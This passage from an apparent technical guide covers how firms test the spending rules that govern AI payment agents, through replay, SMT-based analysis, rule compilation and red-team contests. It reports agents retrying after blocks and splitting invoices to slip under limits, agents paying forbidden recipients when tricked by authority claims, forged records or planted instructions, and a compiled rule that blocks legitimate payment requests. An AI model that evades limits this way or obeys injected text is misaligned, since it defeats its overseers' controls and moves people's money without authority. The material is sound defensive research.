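Each of these files contains a single action, with no clock and no earlier actions. That is enough for rules like A and D, but B and C need sequences of actions. The command also treats a missing field as zero or empty, and any condition that depends on it as false. A rule prohibiting large payments would therefore not apply to a recording with no amount. clawpatrol hides passwords in request headers but not in request bodies, so someone has to check the files for secrets before sharing them.

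When a deliberate change makes a test fail, someone has to correct the expected verdict. This is a weak point, because the quickest way to get a change approved is to edit every failing test until it passes. Suppose the firm cuts rule A's limit to $400. Its midnight test for rule B passes only if the engine allows four payments of $500 and blocks a fifth just after midnight. Rule A now blocks all five. If an engineer changes the first four expected verdicts to "block", the test passes again but can't detect a midnight reset or any other fault in rule B. The correct repair is to use five payments of $400, followed by a sixth just after midnight that the engine should block.

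The owner of the limit should approve changes to expected verdicts, and should not be the person who wrote the code. PayPal has a similar control for changes to a business unit's spending caps. Nobody can approve their own request, and PayPal can tie an approval to the exact edits the reviewer saw, so it detects any later edits.

A suite also becomes outdated even if nobody edits it. Suppliers leave the payee list, test credentials expire, and payment tools gain new fields. After a year nobody may remember why a case should end in a block, and Stripe's history of rule changes goes back only 180 days. Each case needs a sentence explaining where it came from and who decided the verdict. The firm can then delete cases for a supplier that has closed and keep the case for an attack that has not happened for three years.

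### Generating tests from a written requirement

Recorded cases can't cover a payment route the firm has just added. ASSERT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, builds tests from the written requirement instead. A language model turns the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can edit. ASSERT then generates conversations that vary in ways the developer specifies, such as the type of request or the tools available. It runs them against the live agent, records each tool call, and uses another language model to judge whether the agent complied. Microsoft reports that these judges typically agreed with human reviewers in 80% to 90% of cases, while the reviewers agreed with one another in about 90%.

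Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies ASSERT to a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The agent had to verify authorization before reading or changing the records of sensitive customers. The bank's check worked for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called it. The invented firm could make the same mistake by adding a refund tool without routing its calls through the policy engine.

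Microsoft corrected this with the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for applying rules at eight points in an agent's work, including just before and after each tool call. On 72 test prompts, violations fell from 8% to 0%, while a stricter prompt reduced them only to 6%. None of the three versions wrongly refused a permitted request. Zero violations in 72 prompts would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 4%, even if every prompt tested the forbidden behaviour.

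A second test involved people who claimed authority they couldn't prove. No field in the request distinguished them from legitimate customers, so Microsoft used a classifier. On 120 new cases, both the classifier and a sterner prompt eliminated the violations. But the sterner prompt mishandled 47% of permitted requests, while the classifier mishandled 27%, no worse than the original agent. The two would have looked equally good if Microsoft had measured only violations. Microsoft was testing its own products on synthetic cases, and it says the results don't indicate how common such failures are in production.

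The Agent Control Specification also suits regression tests because its engine keeps no memory between calls. Microsoft explains that the surrounding software passes in a snapshot of everything the rule needs, including earlier tool calls and approvals. A firm that stores these snapshots can replay any single decision. Microsoft uses stored snapshots to check that versions of its software in two programming languages return identical verdicts.

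A firm can reject a change if even one of these verdicts differs. Tests on a live agent need more tolerance, because both the agent and the judge may behave differently on a second run. A sensible rule is to repeat the cases several times and reject the change if the failure rate clearly rises. responsibleai's code repository *ASSERT* includes a viewer for comparing each run with a fixed baseline.

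### What a blocked agent does next

The main objection to replay and shadow mode is that a blocked agent may try something else, and those later actions aren't in any log. When the agent proposed paying $450 on Tuesday morning, the engine allowed it, so the log doesn't show what the agent would have done if a $400 limit had blocked the payment.

The answer affects the rest of the replay. If staff pay the three blocked invoices by hand, those payments don't count towards rule B, and the courier's $300 goes through. If the agent splits each invoice into two equal payments, all six are under $400, the total returns to $1,740, and rule B blocks the courier as before. In that case the agent still pays all three invoices, and the new limit has only added three transactions to the accounts.

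Loosening a limit causes the opposite problem, because the log contains reactions to blocks that would no longer happen. Suppose the engine blocked a $550 payment for an invoice and the agent then made two payments of $275. A replay with a $600 limit allows all three, so the firm appears to pay $1,100 for a $550 invoice. The tester has to match payments to invoices and remove the two that followed the block.

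Replay is still reliable up to and including the first changed verdict, because the recorded history until then is exactly what would have happened under the new rule. Later verdicts are less certain, especially those on the same invoice or under rules that depend on running totals. Replay can reliably show that the $400 limit would have stopped Monday's $480 payment, but not how much money would have left the account by Tuesday evening.

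To find out how the agent reacts to a block, the firm can rerun it in a sandbox with the rule enforced. The tester restores the invoices, mailbox, payee list and ledger as they were on Monday, connects the agent to a simulated bank, and watches what it does after each block. Microsoft tested the bank-support agent this way, with the control on while the agent ran, so the recorded tool calls include its reactions. Stripe's sandbox has test cards that trigger a block on demand, which makes the simplest version of this test easy to set up.

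The tester has to repeat each run, since the agent may split an invoice in one run and ask for help in the next. If it never splits an invoice in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The sandbox also needs someone to play the supplier, because an agent might respond to a block by asking for two smaller invoices, and whether that works depends on the supplier's reply. A simulated supplier will reply the way its builders expect a supplier to reply.

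A firm can then enforce the rule on a small part of its real traffic. Stripe lets a business apply a block rule to, say, 5% of matching payments. It treats every retry the same way as the first attempt, because otherwise a blocked payer could usually succeed by trying again. For a card payment without an invoice, Stripe recognizes retries partly by the amount, so a payer who retries with a smaller amount may escape the rule. PayPal starts with a small, named group of people and a fixed end date. The invented firm makes too few payments to learn much from 5% of them, but it could enforce the $400 limit for three or four suppliers for a month and read what the agent did after every block.

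## Checking rules by analysis instead of by test cases

Replay and test suites run particular payments through the rules, so they can miss faults that affect only untested payments. Edge tests of rule A, for example, would miss an exception for one supplier. Analysis examines the text of the rules instead and can cover every possible payment at once.

Testing every possible payment would take too long. Cedar stores a whole number in 64 bits, so the amount alone has about 18 quintillion possible values. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cedar's engine takes a median of 10 microseconds per decision. At that speed, testing every amount would take almost six million years.

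### A spending limit as a question for a solver

Suppose the firm writes rules A and D as a single permission, and a colleague later adds a second permission so that a manager's agent can pay urgent bills.

1. Permit a payment if the payee is on the list and the amount is at most $500.
2. Permit a payment if the agent belongs to a manager.

The colleague assumed that the $500 limit would still apply, but Cedar needs only one matching permission to allow a payment. The firm's edge tests still pass because they all use the ordinary agent.

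Let a be the amount in dollars, L be true if the payee is on the list, and M be true if the agent belongs to a manager. Leaving out rules B and C, the engine allows a payment when this formula is true:

(L and a ≤ 500) or M

To find out whether any payment above $500 can pass, the tester adds that condition:

((L and a ≤ 500) or M) and a > 500

Programs called SMT solvers (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") can check whether any values of a, L and M make the whole formula true. They search the logical combinations and use arithmetic to discard impossible ones. Here, the first permission cannot make the formula true, because a cannot be both at most 500 and above 500. The second requires only that M be true, so the solver returns an example such as a = 500.01, L = false, M = true. The example also shows that the manager's agent can pay someone who isn't on the list.

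If the firm writes rule A as a prohibition instead, the formula becomes

(L or M) and a ≤ 500 and a > 500

No values can make this true, so the solver has proved that no payment above $500 can pass, even if people add more permissions later. Rule D has no such protection because it is still only a permission, so a manager's agent can pay anyone up to $500.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that translates Cedar policies into formulas for a solver. On three sample applications, translating and solving took an average of 75.1 milliseconds per question. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that people can also write many requirements as Cedar policies. For the $500 limit, the tester would write a policy that permits every payment up to $500, then ask the solver whether the firm's rules permit anything that this policy does not.

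The translation has to exclude situations that can't occur, or the solver will raise false alarms. For example, Cedar lets one group contain another, but two groups can never contain each other. A solver that lacks this fact might return an example that depends on such a loop. Stating the fact for all possible groups would prevent this, but the solver might then never reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues state it only for the groups and other items that the policies being analyzed refer to, which is always a finite list. They proved by hand that comparisons of policies then produce neither false alarms nor false assurances. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from June 2025, reports a computer-checked proof.

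The solver can return a correct answer that looks absurd. Suppose rule B is a prohibition that adds the payment to the 24-hour total, with both in cents. If a tester asks whether any payment can get past it, the solver may return a case where the total is about 92 quadrillion dollars. Adding a payment to that total produces a larger whole number than Cedar can store, so the calculation fails and Cedar skips the prohibition. A corrupted record might contain such a total, even though no firm will ever reach it.

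### Conflicts between rules and unintended changes

Some questions don't require anyone to state a limit. AWS's tool looks for four kinds of problem within a set of policies.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A permission adds nothing | One permission lets a manager's agent pay up to $500, and another lets it pay any amount |
| A permission can never apply | It requires an amount above $500 and below $100 |
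| A prohibition cancels a permission | The firm permits payments to one foreign supplier but prohibits all payments abroad |
| The rules block every use of a tool | The firm adds a refund tool and forgets to write a permission for it |

The tool can also compare two versions of a rule set. It reports whether the new version is equivalent to the old one, is more permissive, is less permissive, or both allows some requests that the old one blocked and blocks some that the old one allowed.

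In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service has one long policy that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three shorter policies, one of which prohibits viewing private photos. The new version looks the same but is less permissive, because the prohibition also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. A test would reveal this only if it included an owner opening their own private photo. After the developer rewrites the prohibition as an exception to the public-image permission, the tool confirms that the two versions are equivalent.

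Amazon's service for agents can run this kind of analysis whenever someone adds a policy. According to AWS, the strict setting checks the new policy alongside all existing ones and rejects it if the analysis finds it too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. The other setting accepts any policy that fits the service's description of the tools and their inputs.

Cedar calls such a description a schema, and a separate program, the validator, checks policies against it. Cedar's documentation shows a grammatically correct policy that misspells a field name and compares a username with a number. Without a schema, Cedar cannot detect either mistake.

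The validator also requires a policy to check that an optional field is present before using it. This prevents the error that makes Cedar skip rule B when the 24-hour total is missing, but the payment can still go through. Suppose the firm rewrites the rule to prohibit a payment if the total is present and the payment would take it above $2,000. The validator accepts this version, but when the total is missing, the prohibition doesn't apply and the payment goes through as before. The safe version prohibits every payment unless the total is present and would stay within the limit. A solver can detect the difference between the two versions if someone thinks to ask about a missing total.

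If the schema makes the total a required field, the rule doesn't need to check that it is present. But according to Cedar's documentation, the validator's guarantee covers only requests and data that match the schema, so other software has to reject a call that arrives without a total.

### Checking the engine against a model

Analysis correctly predicts what the engine will do only if the engine follows the same logic as the formulas. Cedar's developers wrote the central parts of the language twice. One version is a model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The other is the Rust engine that customers run. The model is about a tenth as long as the Rust code because it leaves out optimizations, detailed error messages and the code that reads policy files.

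Disselkoen and colleagues proved several facts about the model, including that a matching prohibition always leads to a denial and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever.

The developers used testing, not proof, to check that the Rust code matches the model. Each day, a program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs them through both versions, and reports any disagreement. This comparison found 10 bugs, some of them in the model. In one case, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the developers eventually dropped the feature because it confused users. Random tests of the Rust code alone found another 11 bugs, mostly in the parts that read and format policies.

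Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. One was the endless loop in the validator, which almost no random input would trigger. Another was in the engine's operator for checking group membership. If the firm stored its approved suppliers as a group, rule D would depend on that operator.

Millions of inputs can also be less varied than one would expect. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little of the engine. A newer generator cut that share to 9.7%.

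*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative that generates the enforcement code automatically and proves that it matches the rules, but its language is less expressive. The paper acknowledges that both approaches still require some trust. Still, *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) finds that, of the four existing policy languages it compares, Cedar is the one whose developers have gone furthest in trying to prove its implementation correct. Policies for Open Policy Agent are ordinary programs written in Rego, a more powerful language, and the paper considers them as prone to bugs as any other program. A firm that uses Rego therefore depends more on test cases.

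### Turning a written policy into rules with NOMOS

Cedar's tools need rules already written in Cedar, but many firms have only a policy document. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026) presents a compiler that turns such a document into rules for a policy engine. A language model reads each clause, chooses a condition from a fixed list, and names the tools it applies to. Ordinary code then checks for structural defects that would stop a rule from working. The model reads the document five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that most readings produce.

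Yu and colleagues tried the compiler on the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table shows how many proposed rules had each defect.

| Structural defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | "Authenticate the user first" also blocks the lookups that authenticate users | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | The agent needs approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
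| The rule needs a value that the tool doesn't take | An insurance rule applies to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the rule | The rule requires authentication, but the airline system has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule doesn't name a tool | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |

The totals are 36.7% of the 79 airline candidates and 13.2% of the 53 retail candidates. The compiler repaired five candidates in each set, for example by removing the lookups from the authentication rule, and rejected the others.

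Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained, mostly because the compiler merged duplicates. Of the 79 airline candidates, it rejected 24 as defective and 3 because too few readings agreed on them, then merged 42 duplicates. For retail, it rejected 2 as defective and 1 for lack of agreement, and merged 45 duplicates.

To measure what the checks prevent, Yu and colleagues compiled a second set of candidates with and without them. Without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work. With all the checks, every rule could work. That result is largely to be expected, because their definition of an unworkable rule covers much the same defects as the checks. The comparison is better evidence of how often a language model writes unworkable rules. A more powerful model also made such mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidates needed a value that the tool didn't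 take.

These checks need no solver. They compare the names in a rule with the list of tools and their inputs, which takes milliseconds. But the check for self-blocking rules looks at one rule at a time, so it can miss a deadlock between two. Suppose one rule blocks payments until the agent has verified the supplier, and another blocks verification until the agent has sent a test payment. Each passes the check, but together they prevent the agent from ever paying a new supplier. Yu and colleagues confirmed that their compiler accepts a pair of rules like this. Their employer has not released the compiler, so outsiders can't repeat this test.

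### A sound rule that blocks legitimate work

A rule can pass every structural check and still be the opposite of what the firm wants. Yu and colleagues encountered this in a telecom policy they used during development. One clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks because the tool existed, took the right values, and didn't block its own release.

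Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded sessions of an agent that had worked without any rules. They counted refusals only in sessions where the agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those sessions, or 95.9%. The compiler had also applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The firm could therefore keep that part of the rule and remove the rest.

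A solver wouldn't have found this error by itself. It could have correctly proved that the agent never sends a payment request while a bill is overdue. Similarly, proving that no payment above $500 can pass also proves that the invented firm's agent can never pay the cleaner's $650 bill in one payment. Someone who knows the business has to read what the solver proved and decide whether the firm wants it.

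The replay check can miss mistakes too. It flags only rules that refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful sessions, a threshold that Yu and colleagues set with the telecom case in mind. It flagged none of the final airline and retail rules, but at least one was wrong. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but permits cabin upgrades in another clause, and the compiler's rule blocked both.

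Yu and colleagues had written their own airline rules for comparison, but those contained the same mistake, so both sets gave the same wrong verdict. They found the error by having a language model review individual refusals against the full policy, then checking its objections against the records. A firm could similarly have the policy's owner read a sample of refusals, including some from rules with low refusal rates.

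None of these checks can find a missing rule. The compiler proposed no rules from two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the retail policy's twelve. Some of those sections may contain nothing to enforce, but someone has to read them to find out. Likewise, no analysis of rules A to D alone would reveal that the firm needs a rule against paying the same invoice twice.

### Stored totals, clocks and false data

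The formulas for rule B treat the 24-hour total as another number in the request. A solver can prove that the engine blocks every payment that would take the reported total above $2,000. If the firm's ledger wrongly resets at midnight, it reports a total that is too low, and the engine allows payments that break the written rule. The proof is still valid, but only for the total the engine received. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out a breach when two simultaneous payments are both checked against the total before either is recorded.

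Comparing two rule sets has the same limitation. In the replay with rule A's limit cut to $400, the courier's $300 payment, which the old rules had blocked, passed because the engine had blocked earlier payments. Cedar's analysis would still correctly classify the new rules as less permissive, because for any given amount and total they allow nothing that the old rules blocked.

To cover such cases, the formula has to include the ledger. The tester could describe five payments by their amounts and times, add the engine's method of calculating the total, and ask the solver whether the true 24-hour sum can exceed $2,000. If the engine resets its total at midnight, the solver could return five payments, some before midnight and some after. If the solver finds no violation, the result covers only sequences of five payments. A proof for sequences of any length also has to show that each new payment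 keeps the total within the limit, whatever payments came before it.

The current time also usually comes from outside the rules. In Cutler and colleagues' design, the application passes it to Cedar as part of the request. A February 2026 copy of AWS's *Policy Overview* lists date and time comparisons as unsupported in Amazon's service for agents. Other software there would have to work out which payments fall inside rule B's window, and an analysis of the Cedar policies wouldn't cover that software.

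Analysis also assumes the data in a request is true. If an agent fills in the field that identifies it as a manager's agent, any agent can claim the manager's permission. Yu and colleagues guard against this by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. But their banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and they acknowledge that an attacker who gets a false entry into that history becomes an approved payee. The attacks in their tests could not create such entries, so their results don't measure this risk.

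## Testing with people and models who try to get money out

When the same people write a firm's payment rules and its tests, both can miss the same cases. In adversarial testing, the firm looks for these cases by asking a language model, or a person who gains if they succeed, to try to get money out.

Uchibeke, in *We built a public CTF to stress-test AI agent guardrails ($6,500 prizes)*, recalls that the company's internal tests of its policy engine always passed because they covered only what Uchibeke had imagined. (A CTF, or "capture the flag", is a contest to break into a system built for the purpose.) Before inviting the public, the team spent two weeks attacking the engine and broke three of its eight core rules. The most important failure occurred because the engine judged each call separately, so a forbidden action got through when split into ten small ones. The team noticed this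 only when it looked at a whole session. Uchibeke writes that the team fixed what it found, but Uchibeke's paper on the engine, published the same month, still lists this as a gap in the published specification and leaves running totals to the next version.

These first attackers were the engine's own builders, so some of the benefit came from giving the same people a new goal. Outsiders should find cases the builders can't think of, but only if they have a reason to look in the right places.

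### An exercise with GoCardless's own staff

Employees are the cheapest people for a firm to recruit as test attackers. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes an agent that chats with website visitors and sets up donations from their bank accounts. The agent has handled a live donation under the UK financial regulator's AI testing programme. GoCardless opened a demonstration version to all its staff and asked them to break it.

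Staff held almost 400 conversations with the agent. They sent nonsense text, made up emergencies to pressure it into complying with an illegal request, and impersonated an employee to get confidential information. GoCardless reports that in each case the agent declined or steered the conversation back to donations. It gives no count for each kind of attempt, so a reader can't tell how many people tried to move money.

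Even someone who completely fooled the agent could not have used it to raise the amount, because GoCardless fixes the amount before the conversation starts. The payer enters bank details in a form that the agent can't read, and GoCardless's own systems decide whether the payment succeeded. The exercise therefore tested whether the agent keeps to its task and keeps secrets, but it did not test spending limits. An attack on the money would have to target the form or the software behind it, and GoCardless doesn't mention anyone attacking either.

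The design is worth copying because testers don't need to use conversation to test a value that the agent can't set. The invented firm can't fix its amounts in advance, since every invoice is different, but it could have ordinary software take the amount from the purchase order. Attackers would then have to tamper with the purchase orders to change the amount.

### A public contest with five sets of rules

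In March 2026, Uchibeke's company invited the public to talk five simulated bank agents into transferring money, with a prize pool of $6,500. In September, Uchibeke replayed the attacks against newer models (*APort Vault*, 2026). The collection has 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions, and 97.7% of them date from the first week. Each attack belongs to the level where someone originally tried it.

| Level | Attacks | Largest single payment | Approved recipients | Prize |
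|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 709 | $50,000 | Anyone | None |
| 2 | 938 | $2,500 | Three | None |
| 3 | 578 | $500, with a daily cap as well | One | $500 |
| 4 | 1,293 | $1,000, with an audit code | One | $1,000 |
| 5 | 853 | The agent may not pay at all | None | $5,000 |

Claims of authority (1,609) and plain requests for a transfer (1,423) make up about 69% of the attacks. Attacks that chain several tools or agents are rare, because participants could only chat with one agent.

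Uchibeke ran each attack on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from eight laboratories. Each model received the attacker's last message alone and, separately, the attacker's whole sequence of messages. Uchibeke tested both versions with and without a policy engine between the model and the simulated bank. Of the 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

At Levels 2 to 4, where the rules permit some recipients and forbid others, the agents paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the engine and in 0 of 69,297 runs with it. There were fewer runs with the engine partly because two models have no whole-conversation runs with it. Among the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and version that were run both with and without the engine, the agents paid a forbidden recipient in 105 without it and in 0 with it.

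Even without the engine, only about one run in 550 led to a forbidden payment, and five of the 14 models made none. Uchibeke argues that a firm can't rely on choosing one of those five, because an attack that works on one model mostly fails on others, and untried attacks may work on the models that resisted these. When the models received whole conversations, 73 of the 2,809 attacks at these levels got at least one model to pay a forbidden recipient, and no attack worked on more than five models.

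### Why Uchibeke counts five events

Many benchmarks report one attack success rate. Uchibeke records five events and never merges them.

| Event at Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone (76,842 runs) | With the engine (69,297 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| A payment succeeds | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| The engine gives a verdict | Does not apply | 25,453 calls allowed, 187 denied |
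| A payment goes to an approved recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |
| A payment goes to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The attackers succeeded against the models alone in 37% or 0.2% of runs, depending on which event counts as success. Most of that difference comes from Level 4, where the agent is instructed to make properly documented payments to one approved recipient. Agents at that level requested a payment in 79.4% of runs but paid someone other than that recipient in only 25 of 34,972. A benchmark that treated every request as a failure would penalize agents for following their instructions.

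Counting only payments to forbidden recipients may instead miss some successful attempts. All of these payments followed a message from someone trying to get money out, and even a payment to an approved recipient may be one that nobody owes. Uchibeke did not judge whether any request was legitimate. The invented firm's $480 payment to an approved supplier to whom it owes nothing is an equivalent case. A dishonest supplier already on the list could try to get such payments, and could gain up to $2,000 a day.

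The engine let payments through in 25,370 runs, so it didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Uchibeke warns against reading that count as a measure of accuracy, because every request came from an attack. The benchmark contains no honest customers, so it can't show how often the engine would block one.

Ordinary code determined these outcomes by reading the payment calls. Two language models also judged every run as a check. Across all levels, one identified 99.1% of the unpermitted payments that the code confirmed, and the other 64.4%. A team that can read its simulated bank's records has little reason to use a language model to check whether money moved.

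### What the zero covers

Most of the 69,297 runs did not test the recipient rule. In 43,770 of them the agent never asked to pay anyone, and nearly all the remaining requests named an approved recipient. The engine correctly denied 148 calls because the recipient was forbidden, and those calls were the real test of the rule.

The engine had to pass if it worked at all, because the benchmark defines a forbidden payment by the same list that the engine applies. A few direct calls with listed and unlisted names would have shown that it checks names against the list correctly. The attacks add evidence that fooling the model doesn't change what the engine reads. In 103 attempts at Level 2, participants forged a record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. Replaying those conversations without the engine led seven models to pay a forbidden recipient, in 111 runs in total, but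 no replay got such a payment through with the engine in place.

There is much less evidence on amounts. Of the other 39 denials, 17 concerned an invalid amount, 13 a limit and 9 a missing audit code. The published breakdown doesn't separate limits on a single payment from daily limits. The headline result excludes limits, so a payment above the cap to an approved recipient would not have counted as a failure in either condition. The public data omits the engine's reasons for denials, so outsiders can't check this breakdown directly.

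Level 3 has the rules closest to the invented firm's, with a $500 cap and a daily total. The engine received six payment calls at that level in the whole benchmark, and it allowed four and denied two. Level 4 produced 24,951 calls, but a call well under a limit doesn't test the limit. The invented firm could take these results as good evidence about a rule like D, weak evidence about A, and almost no evidence about B or C.

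At Level 4, Uchibeke ran a local copy of the engine that required a confirmation code in the payment's memo, which the published rules do not. Level 4 supplied about 45% of the matched runs, so much of the zero result comes from a stricter engine than a firm would get by installing the published rules. The effect may be small, since only nine denials cited a missing code. The local and published versions agreed on all 100 cases that Uchibeke compared, but that sample evidently contained no case where the difference mattered.

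The 140 forbidden payments are also less varied than they look, because they came from only 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels. One session accounts for 67 of them, two for half, and ten for 90%. Uchibeke describes this as two dozen people finding something and one person finding it repeatedly, and therefore calculates the uncertainty around the zero by session instead of by run, which gives an upper bound of 0.38%.

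Uchibeke, whose company develops the engine, also designed, ran and analyzed the benchmark, and discloses this. Uchibeke has released the runs and the scoring code, which let others recount the forbidden payments, but has not released the software that ran the contest. A sample of about 300 runs for people to label, which Uchibeke had promised in advance, is also missing. The conflict of interest matters less for the count than for the choice of what to count. A simple comparison works better on recipients than on any other part of the policy.

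### What the prizes rewarded

Contest participants attack whatever earns the prize. The announcement described Level 4 as a challenge to chain small approved actions into a forbidden result, which would have tested a rule like B. But the contest counted any successful payment as a win, including one to an approved recipient within the limits, so a participant who got the agent to make one small permitted payment had no reason to try for a second or a larger one.

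In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, Uchibeke confirms that every win stayed within what the rules allowed. Uchibeke also calls Level 5, which carried $5,000 of the $6,500, "unwinnable by design". The agent had no permission to pay anyone, so only a bug in the engine could have produced a win. All 879 live attempts failed. This is some evidence that the participants couldn't get around the engine from a chat window, but Level 5 had no cap or payee list for them to defeat.

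On CTFtime (2026), a website that lists security contests, one participant reported that nothing they tried at Level 5 changed the verdict, and asked the organizers whether anyone could win it. Uchibeke replied that winning meant bypassing the engine, and that this was the purpose of the contest. Another participant complained that the transaction history needed to solve Levels 2 to 4 appeared only days after the start. Uchibeke answered that the team had added nothing important except hints. If the participant was right, people attacking in the first days faced different tests from those attacking in the last days, but the benchmark treats all their attacks as one group.

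Level 5 did produce one useful result in the replay, which is that the agents often tried again after a block. The instructions at that level were to call the payment tool, with a note that a guard would intercept the call. Of the runs with the engine, 4,960 contained a payment request. The agents made 9,385 calls in those runs, and the engine denied all of them. A firm might therefore want an alert after the second or third denial.

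A firm that hires attackers should pay for the losses it fears. The invented firm could connect its agent to a simulated bank and offer a separate prize for each of these results:

- one payment of more than $500
- more than $2,000 leaving within 24 hours
- a sixth payment within ten minutes
- a payment to an account that isn't on the list
- a second payment for the same invoice

Rules A to D cover the first four. The fifth breaks no rule, and the firm would probably pay that prize within a day. The firm should also check that each prize can in principle be won, perhaps by switching off one rule at a time and confirming that the contest software detects the loss.

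### AgentDojo's banking tasks

A contest takes weeks to organize, and a firm can't hold one for every change to its rules. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a public set of tasks and attacks that anyone can rerun. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 contains 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, 144 of them in banking. The banking pairs combine 16 tasks with nine goals.

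In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The benchmark places the attacker's text in material the agent reads during the task, such as that file or a transaction record. Afterwards, code inspects the simulated account and checks separately whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The agent can do both in the same run, by paying the bill and then paying the attacker. The benchmark also measures how often the agent completes the task when there is no attack, which shows how much a defence interferes with ordinary tasks.

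A firm could place its own policy engine in front of the simulated bank and compare results with and without it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) did this with a gateway that checks payments against a list of known payees, using two current models and 20 pairs in each condition. The standard attack failed every time even without the gateway, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced the agents' success on the user's tasks from 100% to 80%, because its list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. *aiAuthZ* notes that any engine with the same list would have blocked the same calls. Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the invented firm should expect the same problem from rule D whenever it takes on a new supplier.

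Attacks can also fail because the agent does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but that the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The experiments therefore included an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A team that sees no successful attacks should check how many payments the agent made.

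Some of the tasks are themselves flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one where the attacker's text replaces the contents of the bill. The agent can't find out what to pay, so it fails the user's task however well it behaves, and the benchmark understates how useful the agent remains under attack.

*FraudBench* includes more of the limits and history that matter for payment rules. A language model plays a dishonest caller who pursues the fraud and changes approach during the conversation. In ten of the 107 tasks, one precise rule decides the case, as when a request exceeds a cash-machine limit by $10. In others, an ordinary transfer is unsafe because of something the caller admitted earlier. Four agents each handled between 49% and 65% of the tasks safely, with one attempt per task. They had no policy engine and had to find the rules in a collection of 698 documents and apply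 them themselves. An engine should catch the request that is $10 over the limit, but it would catch the unsafe transfer only if somebody recorded the caller's admission in a field the engine could read.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text, so a defence can recognize it without being any better at stopping an attacker who writes a different one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by having a language model revise the attacks over six rounds. The model received only each version's success rate, which a real attacker could work out by counting the payments that arrive.

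The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, across AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks combined.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions in what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects planted instructions in what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
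| DataFilter | Removes planted instructions from what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to a plan, with help from a language model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

On the fixed attack alone, PIGuard looks like the best of the four defences, but it and ProtectAI each cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. The choice of model can also mislead a tester. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence tested on that model would appear to work.

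Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those the user's request requires. Adapting the attack did not help against it, although 7.7% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. Two other systems, ROPE and CaMeL, track where each piece of data came from, and Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack can't defeat either one as long as its policies are correct. Rewording an attack can't defeat a correctly set payment cap either.

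More persuasive wording may sway the agent but not the policy engine, so an attacker who adapts to the engine has to find a payment the rules permit or get a false fact into the data the engine relies on. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks is a good way to check that the engine still enforces its existing rules. It is a poor way to find missing rules, such as one against duplicate invoices, because the attacks never change.

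An attacker can also do more when the user's request leaves more open. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence and the fixed attack, 87.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rates for the two more specific kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. The invented firm's agent is in the middle group, because the firm tells it to pay an invoice and the invoice supplies the amount and the payee. Tests that always state the amount and payee in the request would make the agent look safer than it is.

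APort Vault's replay is a fixed test in this sense. The participants adapted to the agent they faced in March, but the replay sends their messages in the same order whatever the new model replies. A person talking to that model would have adjusted their messages to its replies, so the 140 forbidden payments may understate what the same people could have achieved without the engine.

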